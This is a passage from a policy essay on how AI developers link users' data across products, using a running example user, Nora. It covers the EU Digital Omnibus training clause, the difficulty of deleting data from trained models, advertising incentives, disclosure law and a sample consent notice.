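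By October 21, most member states had changed their minds. The Council, which represents their governments, adopted a negotiating position that includes the clause as Article 88bis. As Cornelißen explains in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), companies wouldn't need consent, but they would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. People could object regardless of the legal basis the company used. Sensitive data, such as health data, could be in a training dataset only incidentally, and a company that found any would have to delete it. If deletion was technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

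None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and it can negotiate with the Council and the Commission only after that.

Supporters mainly make an economic argument. Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister whose government was chairing the Council's negotiations, said the package would cut compliance costs and boost competitiveness (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The two members of Parliament leading work on the package disagree, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Aura Salla believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Marina Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection and doubts that weakening it would make Europe more competitive.

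Governments disagree too. Spain wants to keep requiring companies to justify their use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to a special rule for one technology. Germany pushed hardest to loosen the GDPR but voted against the Council's position, as did Austria and Estonia. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany had wanted an impact assessment first, among other things.

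In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb calls the clause a "digital expropriation". It objects that the clause would cover people who have never used an AI company's products, and things they wrote online decades ago. It also argues that the Council's safeguards merely repeat existing duties, and that the clause would mainly benefit large US companies because they hold the most data. In November, a coalition that includes the French human rights group LDH urged EU lawmakers not to sacrifice people's rights for simplification.

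noyb's claim that any use of personal data for AI would automatically be lawful goes too far if companies still have to weigh people's interests, as Cornelißen says. Its point about large companies is stronger. A company with an email service, a search engine and a social network would gain far more training data from the clause than a start-up with one product.

The clause would also make it matter more whether training counts as combining. The DMA's consent rule for gatekeepers would stay the same, so Meta would still need consent if training counts as combining. If it doesn't, Meta could rely on the new clause. OpenAI and Anthropic could rely on it either way because they aren't gatekeepers.

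### Why deletion is harder after training

A data broker can delete Nora's location trail by erasing every row with her advertising ID. An AI developer can similarly erase her posts from its training dataset, but this doesn't change a model it has already trained. Her posts slightly changed the model's parameters, and every later step of training built on that change. To get the exact model it would have had without her posts, the developer would have to go back to a version saved before they were used and repeat the rest of the training without them. For a large model, this could be extremely expensive.

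Cheaper methods give less assurance that the data is gone. A filter can block answers that contain Nora's details, but it doesn't change the model's parameters. Further training can make the model less likely to repeat her details, but it's hard to prove that they have been removed rather than just suppressed. The Cologne judges acknowledged that people's data can be deleted from a model only to a limited extent, and the Council's fallback for sensitive data rests on the same assumption.

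The timing of a person's choice therefore matters more than it does with a broker. Pesch notes that Meta lets people object only to future training. If Nora objects a year late, Meta can leave her posts out of its next model, but the current one stays as it is. The FTC's order against X-Mode dealt with this kind of problem by requiring the company to destroy the models themselves.

Some developers might argue that a model contains no personal data, so they have nothing to delete. Hamburg's data protection authority took this view of language models in July 2024, but Pesch reports that the authority abandoned it at the Cologne hearing. A Munich court rejected a similar argument about copyright in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025). The court compared original texts with a model's answers to simple prompts, found that the model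 had memorised the texts, and held that this made the model's stored version a copy. If courts treated a memorised home address in the same way, a developer couldn't easily claim that the address had disappeared in training. But the person whose address it was would first have to find a prompt that makes the model reveal it.

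## Are an AI developer's incentives the same as an advertising network's?

The incentives overlap, much more so if the developer sells advertising. Unlike an advertising network, an AI developer has users who may want it to link their data, because linking can improve the answers they get, and who can leave if they dislike what it does. Both differences are real, but there is less evidence for them than one might expect.

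### Four ways to make money from linked data

The table compares how four businesses could profit from Nora's records.

| | Data broker | Advertising network | Assistant funded by advertising | Assistant funded by subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Buyers of data, such as marketers and insurers | Advertisers | Advertisers | Users |
| What linking adds to revenue | Fuller records to sell | Better targeting and measurement | Better targeting and measurement, and answers that may keep people using it | Answers that may win or keep subscribers |
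| What Nora gets | Almost nothing | Free apps and perhaps more relevant advertisements | A free assistant and perhaps better answers | Perhaps better answers |
| Whether she can leave | She can request deletion in some places | She can refuse tracking, but can't easily see which apps contain the network's code | Yes, but she may lose the assistant's memory of her | Yes, with the same loss |
| Who bears the harm | Nora | Nora | Mostly Nora, though the company may lose a user | Mostly Nora, though the company may lose her payments |

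If an insurer misreads Nora's joined record and charges her more, none of these companies pays the difference. The broker doesn't lose a customer, because Nora was never its customer. An AI developer could lose her as a customer, but only if she finds out what happened and traces it back to the developer.

A data broker makes money by selling copies of a user's record, but an AI developer that sells targeted advertisements through its assistant can earn more by keeping the record to itself, so that advertisers have to come back to the developer each time they want to reach that user.

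Real AI companies don't fit fully into either of the last two columns. OpenAI earns money from subscriptions, business customers and advertising. Anthropic has no advertising, but subscriptions brought in only about 20% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), a Chinese analysis of the company's share prospectus. The rest came from customers who pay by usage. That gives Anthropic a reason to encourage linking too, since an assistant that works through someone's email and files uses more computing than one that answers a short question. Anthropic also counts the computing that free users consume as a sales and marketing cost, and it can profit when a free user later brings the product to work.

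### Does personalisation improve the answers?

Combining data from different apps obviously helps an assistant with some requests. It can't tell Nora whether a hospital appointment clashes with a shift unless it has access to both. It is much less clear that knowing more about her makes an assistant better in general.

In *Tailored to you* (2026), Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind. They asked people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, and analysed the results for 992 people who completed all five sessions. One group's chatbot had no information from earlier sessions. A second group's chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile the researchers had built from a long questionnaire. The third group's setup is the closest to linking, because the chatbot had information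 people hadn't given it in conversation.

People in both personalised groups noticed that the chatbot had more information about them, but they didn't find it more useful or feel closer to it than the group without personalisation. All three groups rated it more useful as the days went by. However, the number of personal details people disclosed rose faster in the group whose chatbot had a memory. The count averaged 3.34 in that group and 3.04 in the group without personalisation, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. If the pattern holds, memory could give a developer more data without giving users noticeably better help.

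*MemUse* (2026) found something similar in 1,270 sessions with 29 users. Whether the assistant had a memory system didn't predict their satisfaction. Users were more satisfied when a conversation continued earlier topics and when the answers mentioned specific personal details. This suggests that memory helps only if the assistant uses it well, although people may also return to old topics because they were already satisfied.

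Personalisation can also make answers worse. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) describes assistants that favour what they have learned about a person over what the person is asking for now. If Nora has spent months asking for quiet holidays near home, an assistant might keep suggesting them even after she asks for something adventurous.

People may also want less linking than a developer would like to offer. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of 20 people using ChatGPT for software work, participants liked personalisation that saved them effort. But they worried about privacy and tended to prefer memory limited to one project over memory of their personal lives.

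None of these studies gave an assistant people's real email, searches or purchases. Such data could help with practical tasks far more than a questionnaire helps with relationship advice. Still, the studies are evidence against assuming that users benefit whenever a company links more data.

### How easily can people leave?

Most people can try another assistant within minutes, and many have tried more than one. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 170 active users had used an average of 2.83 chat assistants in six months, and that only 17.6% had used just one. The study infers that switching costs are low.

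More people try a second assistant than rely on one, though. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 US users. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied mainly on different assistants for different tasks. Someone who uses two assistants may also find it hard to give up the one that has the most information about them.

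The case for lock-in is mostly theoretical so far. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that people who switch assistants lose the old one's knowledge of them and have to teach the new one, and that this loss can be psychological as well as practical. *The Memory Wars* (2025) calls AI memory the strongest form of lock-in yet, but doesn't measure it against other kinds. Zou also expects accumulated context to make switching harder, but the survey doesn't estimate by how much.

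Companion chatbots provide the clearest examples. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on them, describes users who save conversation logs or try to rebuild a companion elsewhere. Copying the logs doesn't necessarily recreate the companion, because its behavior also depends on a model the company controls. Complaints can still work, as when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o and then restored it for paying users after people protested.

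An assistant's memory may tie people to it more than linked accounts do. If Nora moves from Gemini to ChatGPT, she can connect the same Gmail account, but the notes Gemini has made about her are harder to move.

### Would people leave over privacy?

A developer has little reason to fear losing users over a practice they haven't heard of, and users often don't know what happens to their data. In Zou's survey, more than 80% of people were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on them. Only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Knowing the training policy was a better predictor of protective steps, such as deleting history, than being concerned was.

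Zou also asked people to choose between imaginary plans that differed in price and in how the company handled data. From their choices, Zou estimated what they would pay each month to avoid three practices:

| Practice | Value of avoiding it |
|---|---|
| Human review of conversations | $11.20 |
| Sponsored content in answers | $6.46 |
| Training on conversations | $2.97 |

For highly sensitive tasks, the value people put on avoiding human review rose to $15.24, and on avoiding training to $4.35. People may overstate what they would pay when the money is imaginary, so the ranking is more reliable than the amounts. Zou works for a company called Profound. None of the plans involved linking data across products. Still, the low value people put on avoiding training suggests that few would leave a service because it trained on their data, even though the effects of training are the hardest to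 undo.

Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that most members of its consumer panel would accept advertisements in exchange for free access, but didn't want companies to use or sell their personal data without permission. People who accept advertisements in a chatbot may therefore still object to advertisements chosen using their conversations.

### What changes when an assistant sells advertising

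In November 2024, OpenAI said it had no current interest in putting advertisements in ChatGPT. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) advised readers not to rely on this, because Google's search engine, Facebook and Instagram had all started without advertising. OpenAI began testing advertisements 15 months later.

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the annual rate of advertising revenue at $1 billion in August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday. These rates are a short period's sales scaled up to a full year, so a busy shopping week inflates them. OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion in 2026, so advertising is still a small part of its business.

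OpenAI expects advertising to bring in 36% of its revenue by 2030, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI centers revenue ambitions on ads and ChatGPT Go* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* describes a forecast from the start of 2026 that subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan would fall by 80% to about 9 million, while subscribers to the $8-a-month Go plan, which shows advertisements, would grow to 112 million. At US prices, each person who moves from Plus to Go pays $144 less a year, which OpenAI has to make up from new users or advertising.

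Several of its incentives then become the same as an advertising network's:

- **Knowing more about each person.** MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies were complaining about weak results shortly before OpenAI announced the $1 billion figure. Better targeting is an obvious way to answer them.
- **Seeing purchases elsewhere.** An advertiser will pay more if OpenAI can show that its advertisements lead to sales, which is what the measurement pixel is for.
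- **Keeping people in the product.** More time in ChatGPT means more chances to show advertisements, even if a shorter conversation would have helped the person just as much.
- **Making linking the default.** Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, reports that personalised advertisements are on by default where OpenAI offers them, whereas Pogorelec had described a choice to opt in.

Anthropic used the argument about engagement to explain why it keeps advertisements out of Claude. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* adds that advertising incentives tend to expand once they become part of revenue targets. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, since it was competing with ChatGPT and earned most of its money from businesses, but Google's change to its Gmail promise fits the prediction. Anthropic also left itself room to change course, promising only to be transparent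 about its reasons if it did.

The shift isn't inevitable or complete. Zoltan notes that Perplexity phased out its advertisements in late 2025, and that OpenAI keeps its own out of chats about health and politics, so Nora's question about Parkinson's disease shouldn't prompt an advertisement. An advertising network that depends on other companies' apps has less reason to set such limits, because people rarely know its name.

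### What a fine does to the sums

An invented example shows why a fine may not deter a developer from linking user data. Suppose a developer has 100 million users and earns $6 a year from each by linking their data, or $600 million in total. It thinks there is a 30% chance of a $200 million fine. The expected fine is 0.3 × $200 million = $60 million, or 60 cents a user, so linking still earns $5.40 a user after one year. At the same odds, the fine would have to be $2 billion to cancel out that year's gain.

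Other penalties cost more. Suppose linking would earn the developer $30 a user over a five-year planning period, and the regulator decides the case after two years. A ban on use would take away the last three years' earnings, or $18 a user. Forced deletion would also require the developer to destroy a model and spend $1 billion, or $10 a user, to replace it.

| Penalty if the developer loses | Cost per user if it loses | Expected cost at 30% | Expected gain left from $30 |
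|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $2 | $0.60 | $29.40 |
| Fine and ban on use | $20 | $6.00 | $24.00 |
| Fine, ban on use and forced deletion | $30 | $9.00 | $21.00 |

The expected gain per user is gT − p(f + g(T − t) + d). Here g is the yearly gain, f the fine and d the cost of deletion, all per user. T is the number of years planned, t the number of years before the decision, and p the chance of losing.

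The ban adds nine times as much to the expected cost as the fine does, but linking is profitable in every row. Even a developer certain to lose would break even under all three penalties, because it would keep $12 from the first two years and pay $12 for the fine and the new model. At a 30% chance of losing, linking would be profitable unless a replacement model cost at least $8 billion.

Unlike the penalties, a consent rule applies from the first day. If the developer obeyed the rule and 45% of users refused, as the European Commission found for some gatekeepers, it would earn $16.50 a user over five years instead of $30. That is less than it could expect under any of the penalties.

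Losing users can matter more than any of this. If each user also pays $240 a year, the price of ChatGPT Plus, linking loses money once about 2.4% of them leave because of it. Departures matter much less to a developer funded by advertising. OpenAI's advertising revenue, at a rate of $3 billion a year, comes to at most $3 for each of its more than one billion weekly users, though many of them never see an advertisement. A developer that earned only $3 a year from each user apart from linking would still profit from linking unless two-thirds of them left.

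### Who would gain from limits on linking?

Limits on linking could weaken the largest companies or protect them, depending on which data they cover.

The argument that limits on linking user data across apps would help competition starts with data that rivals can't get. In December 2025, EU regulators pointed out in the DMA High-Level Group's *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence* that gatekeepers don't share their user data with other companies. When people use a gatekeeper's assistant, it collects more data, which can improve the assistant and attract more people. A limit on linking would keep the company from also using data from its search engine or social network to improve the assistant.

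The opposite argument is that a newcomer needs outside data because it has few products of its own. Google can learn from Nora's Gmail receipts what she buys, whereas OpenAI has to get a shop to install its pixel. A rule that covered only data from other companies would stop OpenAI's pixel but not Google's linking of data across its own products, much as Apple's tracking prompt spared companies with plenty of their own data. Battelle (2026) says in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* that Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple receive 63% of digital advertising spending and that all four have far more data than OpenAI.

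A rule that treated both kinds of linking alike could still burden small companies more, because a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and consent screens over more users. The EU regulators want to avoid rules that overburden small firms, but their paper doesn't measure the burden.

So far, having many products hasn't guaranteed success with assistants. In Zou's survey, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of US users, compared with 25% for Gemini, 4% for Microsoft's Copilot and under 1% for Meta AI. OpenAI has fewer other products to draw on than Google, Microsoft or Meta. But the survey took place in June 2026, only about three months after Google offered Personal Intelligence to free users in the US, so it may have been too early to show how linking data across apps affects Gemini's popularity.

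Data portability, the right to take one's data to another company, could help newcomers without giving them access to everyone's records. EU regulators expect it to make switching easier, and both the GDPR and the DMA provide for it. Portability also creates another copy of sensitive data. If Nora moves her chat history to a new assistant, a second company learns about her question on Parkinson's disease. She would at least know which company received it, whereas she can't tell who receives her data from a tracking pixel on a shop's website.

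## What would a disclosure rule for linked data have to say?

A disclosure rule for linked data would have to require a company to name the products whose data it links, how it matches the records, what it uses them for and what happens if someone refuses. AI developers already publish some of this, but across so many documents that even researchers struggle to piece it together. Better notices would make it easier to hold companies to what they say, but notices alone are much less likely to change what most people agree to.

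### What AI developers disclose

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) studied what six US developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) disclosed about their chatbots. They started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened an account with each chatbot to collect what the company showed new users. This gave them 28 documents, which they coded by hand using categories drawn mostly from California's privacy law. A second team member checked each person's work.

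According to the paper's abstract, four of the six developers appear to train on customers' data from their other products, but its table of training sources marks only Google, Meta and Microsoft, so three is the safer figure. Microsoft listed data from Bing, MSN and people's interactions with advertisements. Meta listed posts, photos and captions, but not private messages. OpenAI ruled out the practice, and Amazon's and Anthropic's policies either did not mention it or were unclear. Even after reading everything, the researchers found it hard to tell whether data from one product, such as Google Docs, was used to train another, such as Gemini.

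In nearly every case, the secondary documents disclosed practices that the main policy left out. For ChatGPT alone, the researchers coded six documents, four of them FAQ pages. Amazon's privacy policy didn't mention AI training, so they had to rely on a notice inside the chatbot. Most of the companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary documents, so a company can change an important practice without most users hearing of it.

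These findings concern what companies reserve the right to do. King and colleagues assume that a company that says it "may" train on some data is doing so unless it rules this out. A cautious user might sensibly assume the same, but the assumption isn't evidence of what the company does.

Since May 2025, Meta and Google have both found new advertising uses for linked data. On April 30, 2026, according to The Keyword, OpenAI updated its US policy to disclose that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners. It also turned marketing cookies on by default for free users.

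In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. What people disclose in a Gemini or Grok chat can reach the company's other services, often automatically. At least two of the five providers let a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down override a person's training opt-out for the whole conversation, without warning.

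OpenAI's EU policy is more specific. Cornelißen (2026), in *ChatGPT-Werbung*, describes its three options for people on the Free and Go plans:

| Option | Data used for advertisements | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised advertisements | Account data, content, usage, device information and earlier chats | Consent |
| Generic advertisements | Current chat, location, time of day and type of device | Legitimate interests |
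| Free without advertisements | Not described | Not described |

Users can tell from this that earlier chats count only under the first option. But the third comes "with additional restrictions" that the policy doesn't explain, so they can't tell what they would give up by choosing it. The default also depends on where users live. Christakis reports that personalisation was on by default when OpenAI began testing advertisements in the US, whereas its EU policy relies on consent.

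### Do people read notices, and can they trust them?

Consumers rarely read privacy policies, and King and colleagues cite an estimate that reading them would take hundreds of hours. Christakis cites a UK study in which 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. In Zou's US survey, most people didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on their conversations.

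Shorter notices are easier to read, but they can be wrong. Apple requires every app in its store to carry a privacy label listing the kinds of data the app collects, and relies on developers to fill in the labels. Kollnig and colleagues compared labels with what apps did and found that, of the apps labeled as collecting no data, about four in five contained a tracking SDK and about two-thirds contacted a known tracking company's server when first opened. Some of that contact may have been harmless, but the labels were a poor guide to what the apps did.

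The labels also fit linked data poorly because they have a category for data used to track people across other companies' products, but none for data that a company combines across its own. Lüthje's *Data protection for AI chatbots* describes a comparison of ten chatbots' labels by Surfshark, a VPN seller. Meta AI declared the most kinds of data, and ChatGPT declared significantly more than a year earlier. A longer list can mean that a company collects more data or that it reports its collection more honestly.

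Summaries go out of date too. Handysektor (2026), a German media-education project for young people, published a one-page guide to ChatGPT's terms that lists "no advertising". OpenAI launched advertisements in 31 European countries in late August 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI ads’ use of sensitive information questioned by EU lawmaker Gozi* (2026).

A setting can mislead people as badly as a notice can. In *Rodriguez v. Google*, a US class action that began in 2020, the plaintiffs had turned off a setting called Web & App Activity. MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026) reports their complaint that Google kept collecting data about their app use through Analytics for Firebase, code that can record what people do in an app. Google answered that the data was pseudonymous and that it didn't associate the data with anyone's Google account.

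In September 2025, a jury found against Google and awarded $425 million. The class covers about 98 million people, and Judge Richard Seeborg awarded their lawyers $146.8 million, according to Law360's *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M*. That leaves less than $3 a person. He also refused to throw out the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026). Google filed a notice of appeal on September 21, 2026, so the verdict may not stand.

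The case depended largely on what people thought "off" meant. A company that keeps collecting data after someone turns a setting off, even without linking that data to their account, should have to tell them so next to the switch.

People who can't see what a company links may also struggle to sue over it. In July 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action over Gemini's alleged access to people's email, chats and video calls, though the plaintiffs may file an amended complaint. Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now* explains that they hadn't been specific enough about what data Google accessed or what future harm they might face. Usually only the company knows which records it has linked, unless it has to show each user.

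### What the law already requires

The GDPR has separate rules for data a company collects from the person (Article 13) and data it gets elsewhere (Article 14). Under both, the company must disclose its purposes and legal basis, who receives the data, and how long the data will be kept. Only Article 14 requires it to disclose the kinds of data and where they came from.

If the chatbot company gets Nora's location history from an unrelated weather company, it must tell her the source, normally within a month. If it runs the weather app itself, it collected the data from her, so Article 14 doesn't apply. It must still tell her about any new purpose before using the data for it, but the GDPR doesn't explicitly require it to name the weather app as the source.

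A company that leaves something out can lose its right to use the data. On September 17, 2026, the Regional Court of Cologne ruled on My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat. Before people first used it, they had to press "Okay" on a notice that the chatbot could use their information to personalise their experience, including advertisements. Pfitzer (2026), in *Sensible Daten im KI-Chatbot*, sets out the main points of the ruling:

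- Pressing "Okay" wasn't valid consent.
- Snap, the company behind the app, couldn't rely on legitimate interests, partly because it hadn't told people what those interests were when it collected their data.
- A warning not to share sensitive information, on a subpage of the privacy information, didn't help Snap because most users would never see it.

The court rejected Snap's argument that people who ignored its warning had forced their sensitive data on it. The consumer federation that sued had argued that Snap's chatbot, My AI, deliberately encourages people to share personal data, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen* (2026). The judges noted that the chatbot itself invited users to ask it all sorts of questions.

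The ruling could matter for ChatGPT. The court found that Snap used people's messages to decide which advertisements to show, although Snap had described the advertisements as merely contextual. It also held that legitimate interests, the basis OpenAI gives for its generic advertisements, don't allow a company to use sensitive data. OpenAI could point to differences between the two services, and a regional court's reading doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

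German regulators have focused on personalised advertising in chatbots. LfD Niedersachsen (2026), the data protection authority of Lower Saxony, warned about its privacy risks on October 1, and Hamburg's authority published advice at about the same time. According to Stiftung Datenschutz's *DatenschutzWoche vom 05. Oktober 2026* (2026), OpenAI would build personality profiles of users who opt in, based on their chats and other data.

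California requires companies to disclose what categories of data they collect, for what purposes, and how long they keep each one. A separate California law on training data took effect in 2026, but King and colleagues expected little from it because it requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce.

The FTC has no general disclosure rule, but the consent standard in its orders against location brokers requires a clear notice separate from the privacy policy. In February 2024, its staff also warned AI companies that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it starts using people's data for AI training and tells them only through a retroactive change to its privacy policy. The warning would apply most clearly to data a company collected under an earlier promise.

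The FTC is now asking AI companies for information directly. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies with companion-style chatbots, including Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, to explain, among other things, how they use or share personal information from conversations. It has since subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October 2026, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. These are requests for evidence, not findings that anyone broke the law, and users may never see much of what the FTC learns from the answers.

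Utah's law on mental health chatbots, in force since May 2025, requires the chatbot to label any advertisement and disclose the business relationship behind it. The law also bars the company from using what a person types to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, unless the advertisement is for the chatbot itself. The company generally can't sell or share people's messages either. But the law covers only chatbots that a company presents as offering therapy or help with a mental health condition, or that a reasonable person would see that way, so it wouldn't cover Nora's question about a tremor to a general-purpose assistant.

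### Nine things to disclose

The failures above suggest nine items for a notice about linked data. Existing law covers some of them well and others not at all.

| Item | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| Product the data comes from | Only if the company didn't collect it from the person | Categories of sources |
| Type of data | Only if the company didn't collect it from the person | Categories |
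| Identifier that joins the records | No | No |
| Each use | Purposes and legal basis | Purposes |
| Recipients | Names or categories | Categories |
| Retention | Period, or how the company sets it | Period, or how the company sets it |
| Default | No | No |
| Effect of refusing | Only where law or a contract requires the data | Not in general |
| Notice before a change | Yes, for a new purpose | Yes, for an incompatible new purpose |

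The rule would have to make companies name the identifier they use to join records, because knowing it can help people keep their records apart. If Nora knows that a company matches records by email address, she can give the weather app a different address. If the company matches by phone number or by patterns in her behaviour instead, a second address won't protect her, and she needs to know that too.

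The list of uses should separate answering questions, recommending content, advertising and training. It should also cover what the company infers from the joined record, because a notice could truthfully list locations, orders and conversations without giving Nora any idea that together they suggest an illness.

For the same reason, a company needs to disclose how long it keeps each kind of data. It might delete Nora's locations after 90 days but keep the label "probable patient" for years. If it trains a model on the joined record, it can't promise to remove her data from that model, and it should say so before she agrees.

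The disclosed recipients should include companies that only process the data on the developer's behalf. Christakis points out that a developer can truthfully promise not to sell conversations while sharing them with hosting companies, human reviewers and customer-support services. This sharing is often necessary and contracts limit it, but users usually can't find out who receives their conversations.

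The last three items matter most to someone deciding what to do, because they cover what happens if the person ignores the notice, what they lose by refusing, and whether the company can change the terms later. Google's exception to its Gmail promise shows why a company needs to ask users again before putting their data to a new use, not just update its policy.

### A sample notice

Suppose the chatbot company wants to link Nora's conversations to her records from the weather app and the shop, and to use the result only to answer her questions. It could show her this:

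> **Link your location and shopping history to your chats?**
>
> If you agree, we'll get your location history from your weather app and your orders from your online shop. We'll match them to your chats using your email address, user@example.com.
>
> We'll use the linked data to answer your questions. It could reveal things you haven't told us, such as an illness, and we could get them wrong.
>
> We won't use it for advertisements or to train AI. Our hosting company will store it for us but can't use it. Nobody else will receive it.
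>
> We'll delete the linked data, and anything we've worked out from it, after 90 days or as soon as you turn linking off.
>
> Linking is off unless you turn it on. If you say no, you can still use everything you use now, but our answers won't take your locations or orders into account.
>
> We'll ask you again before we change any of this.
>
> **Link my data** | **Don't link**

Most people could read this notice in under a minute, mainly because the company wants to do only one thing with the data. If it also wanted to use the linked record for advertising and training, it would need to explain both uses and ask about each separately. A company whose notice is getting too long may be trying to cover too many uses with one agreement.

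The timing of a disclosure also matters. Christakis recommends that a chatbot tell people at the moment it shares data with another service, and let them turn the sharing off. Nora might see the line "I used your location history for this" above an answer. It would remind her of a choice she made months ago and show her what the company had linked. But she would soon stop noticing it if it appeared above every answer.

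Even a perfect notice informs only the person who sees it. If the tremor is her father's, the linked record contains information about his health that nobody has asked his permission to use.

### Is a good notice enough?

Disclosure is less burdensome than the alternatives, and it doesn't prevent linking that people want. It can work even when few users read it, because journalists, researchers and regulators do. Open Terms Archive found the wider uses in Meta's policies this way. If a company's practices differ from its notice, the FTC can accuse it of deception.

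A company that makes specific statements can be caught breaking them, so it has a reason to stay vague. King and colleagues describe policies so general that they could cover almost any use of a product. A disclosure rule would therefore have to require specifics and prohibit phrases like "to improve our services". Even then, the rule would let a company do almost anything it was willing to describe.

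Opt-in consent would better protect people who ignore notices. King and colleagues want policymakers to require it for training AI models on conversations. When EU rules require gatekeepers to ask people before linking their data, a large share refuse, which suggests that an opt-out system would have linked many people's data against their wishes.

Developers can reasonably object to requiring opt-in consent for training. Microsoft tells users that more diverse conversations help its models understand regional languages and cultural references. If only a small and unusual group opts in, the model could work less well for everyone else. This is a better argument for training on conversations than for linking them to records of hospital visits, and it doesn't justify using either to choose advertisements.

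Opt-in has weaknesses too. Companies can design screens that push people towards agreeing, and someone who sees ten requests a week may accept them all to get on with what they were doing. Snapchat's "Okay" button is an extreme case, since people had to press it before they could use the chatbot. Regulators would have to check the design of the screens as well as the wording.

A ban protects people whether or not they click "agree". It makes the most sense for uses that hardly anyone wants. Christakis cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of over 2,000 US adults, in which only 5% accepted chatbot companies selling or sharing health information for purposes such as targeted advertising.

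Deciding what to ban is difficult. Utah's law is too narrow to cover most conversations about health, because people have them with general-purpose assistants. A ban on advertising based on health data would cover Nora's question but might miss her cutlery. A ban on linking health data for any purpose would cover more, but it would also stop an assistant from checking her hospital appointments against her shifts. Banning only particular uses, such as advertising, would avoid that problem but still cost developers revenue that helps pay for free assistants, and some people would rather have a free assistant than the ban.

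### Keeping sensitive conversations separate

Disclosure, consent and bans all depend on a company obeying rules about data it can still read. Christakis proposes limiting what the company is able to do. Under Sealed Mode, a chatbot would offer a clearly labelled space for sensitive subjects, starting with health and wellbeing, with six protections on by default:

1. The company doesn't use the conversations for training or improving its models, apart from narrow safety exceptions that it defines in advance.
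2. Any memory stays inside the sealed space, where the user can see and delete it.
3. The space contains no advertisements, and nothing from it influences advertisements elsewhere.
4. The company keeps the conversations for a strictly limited time and deletes them quickly by default.
5. Staff don't routinely read them, and any exceptions follow set criteria and leave a record.
6. Strict access controls, tamper-proof logs and periodic independent reviews back up the other protections.

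Sealed Mode would restrict what the company does with a conversation, whereas the temporary chats that some assistants already offer mainly keep it out of the user's history. Sealed Mode would also let Nora return to her tremor next month without explaining everything again.

Christakis argues that the technology for Sealed Mode exists. Apple's Private Cloud Compute processes AI requests on servers built so that Apple can't see the data or keep it afterwards. Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp uses specialised hardware with a similar aim. Both examples support the claim only in part, because they protect data by not keeping it after the request is finished. Sealed Mode would have to store conversations while keeping the company's staff and other systems away from them. Meta has announced a confidential version of Muse with a key that only the user holds, which would be a closer test.

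People would also have to choose the sealed space before they typed anything sensitive. Nora might do so for a question about Parkinson's disease, but not when she asks where to buy easy-grip cutlery. The chatbot could move such questions there automatically, but it would first have to analyse them for signs of illness. And a company could treat the sealed space as permission to use everything outside it more freely.

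Someone would need to check that the space was sealed. Christakis considers company pledges, technical standards with certification, and official seals from data protection authorities without choosing between them, but insists on some form of independent verification. With only a pledge, users would still be relying on the company's word.

Money could be a larger obstacle than technology. A developer that depends on advertising would earn nothing from its users' most private conversations, so it might charge for the sealed space or make it hard to find. A law could require the space to be free, but the developer would then have to cover the cost of running it some other way.

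Sealed Mode also wouldn't stop anyone from linking Nora's hospital visits to her shopping, because neither record comes from a conversation. It would still allow useful linking if data could move into Sealed Mode but not out. Nora could let the sealed assistant read her calendar to check an appointment against her shifts, while her question and the answer stayed in Sealed Mode.
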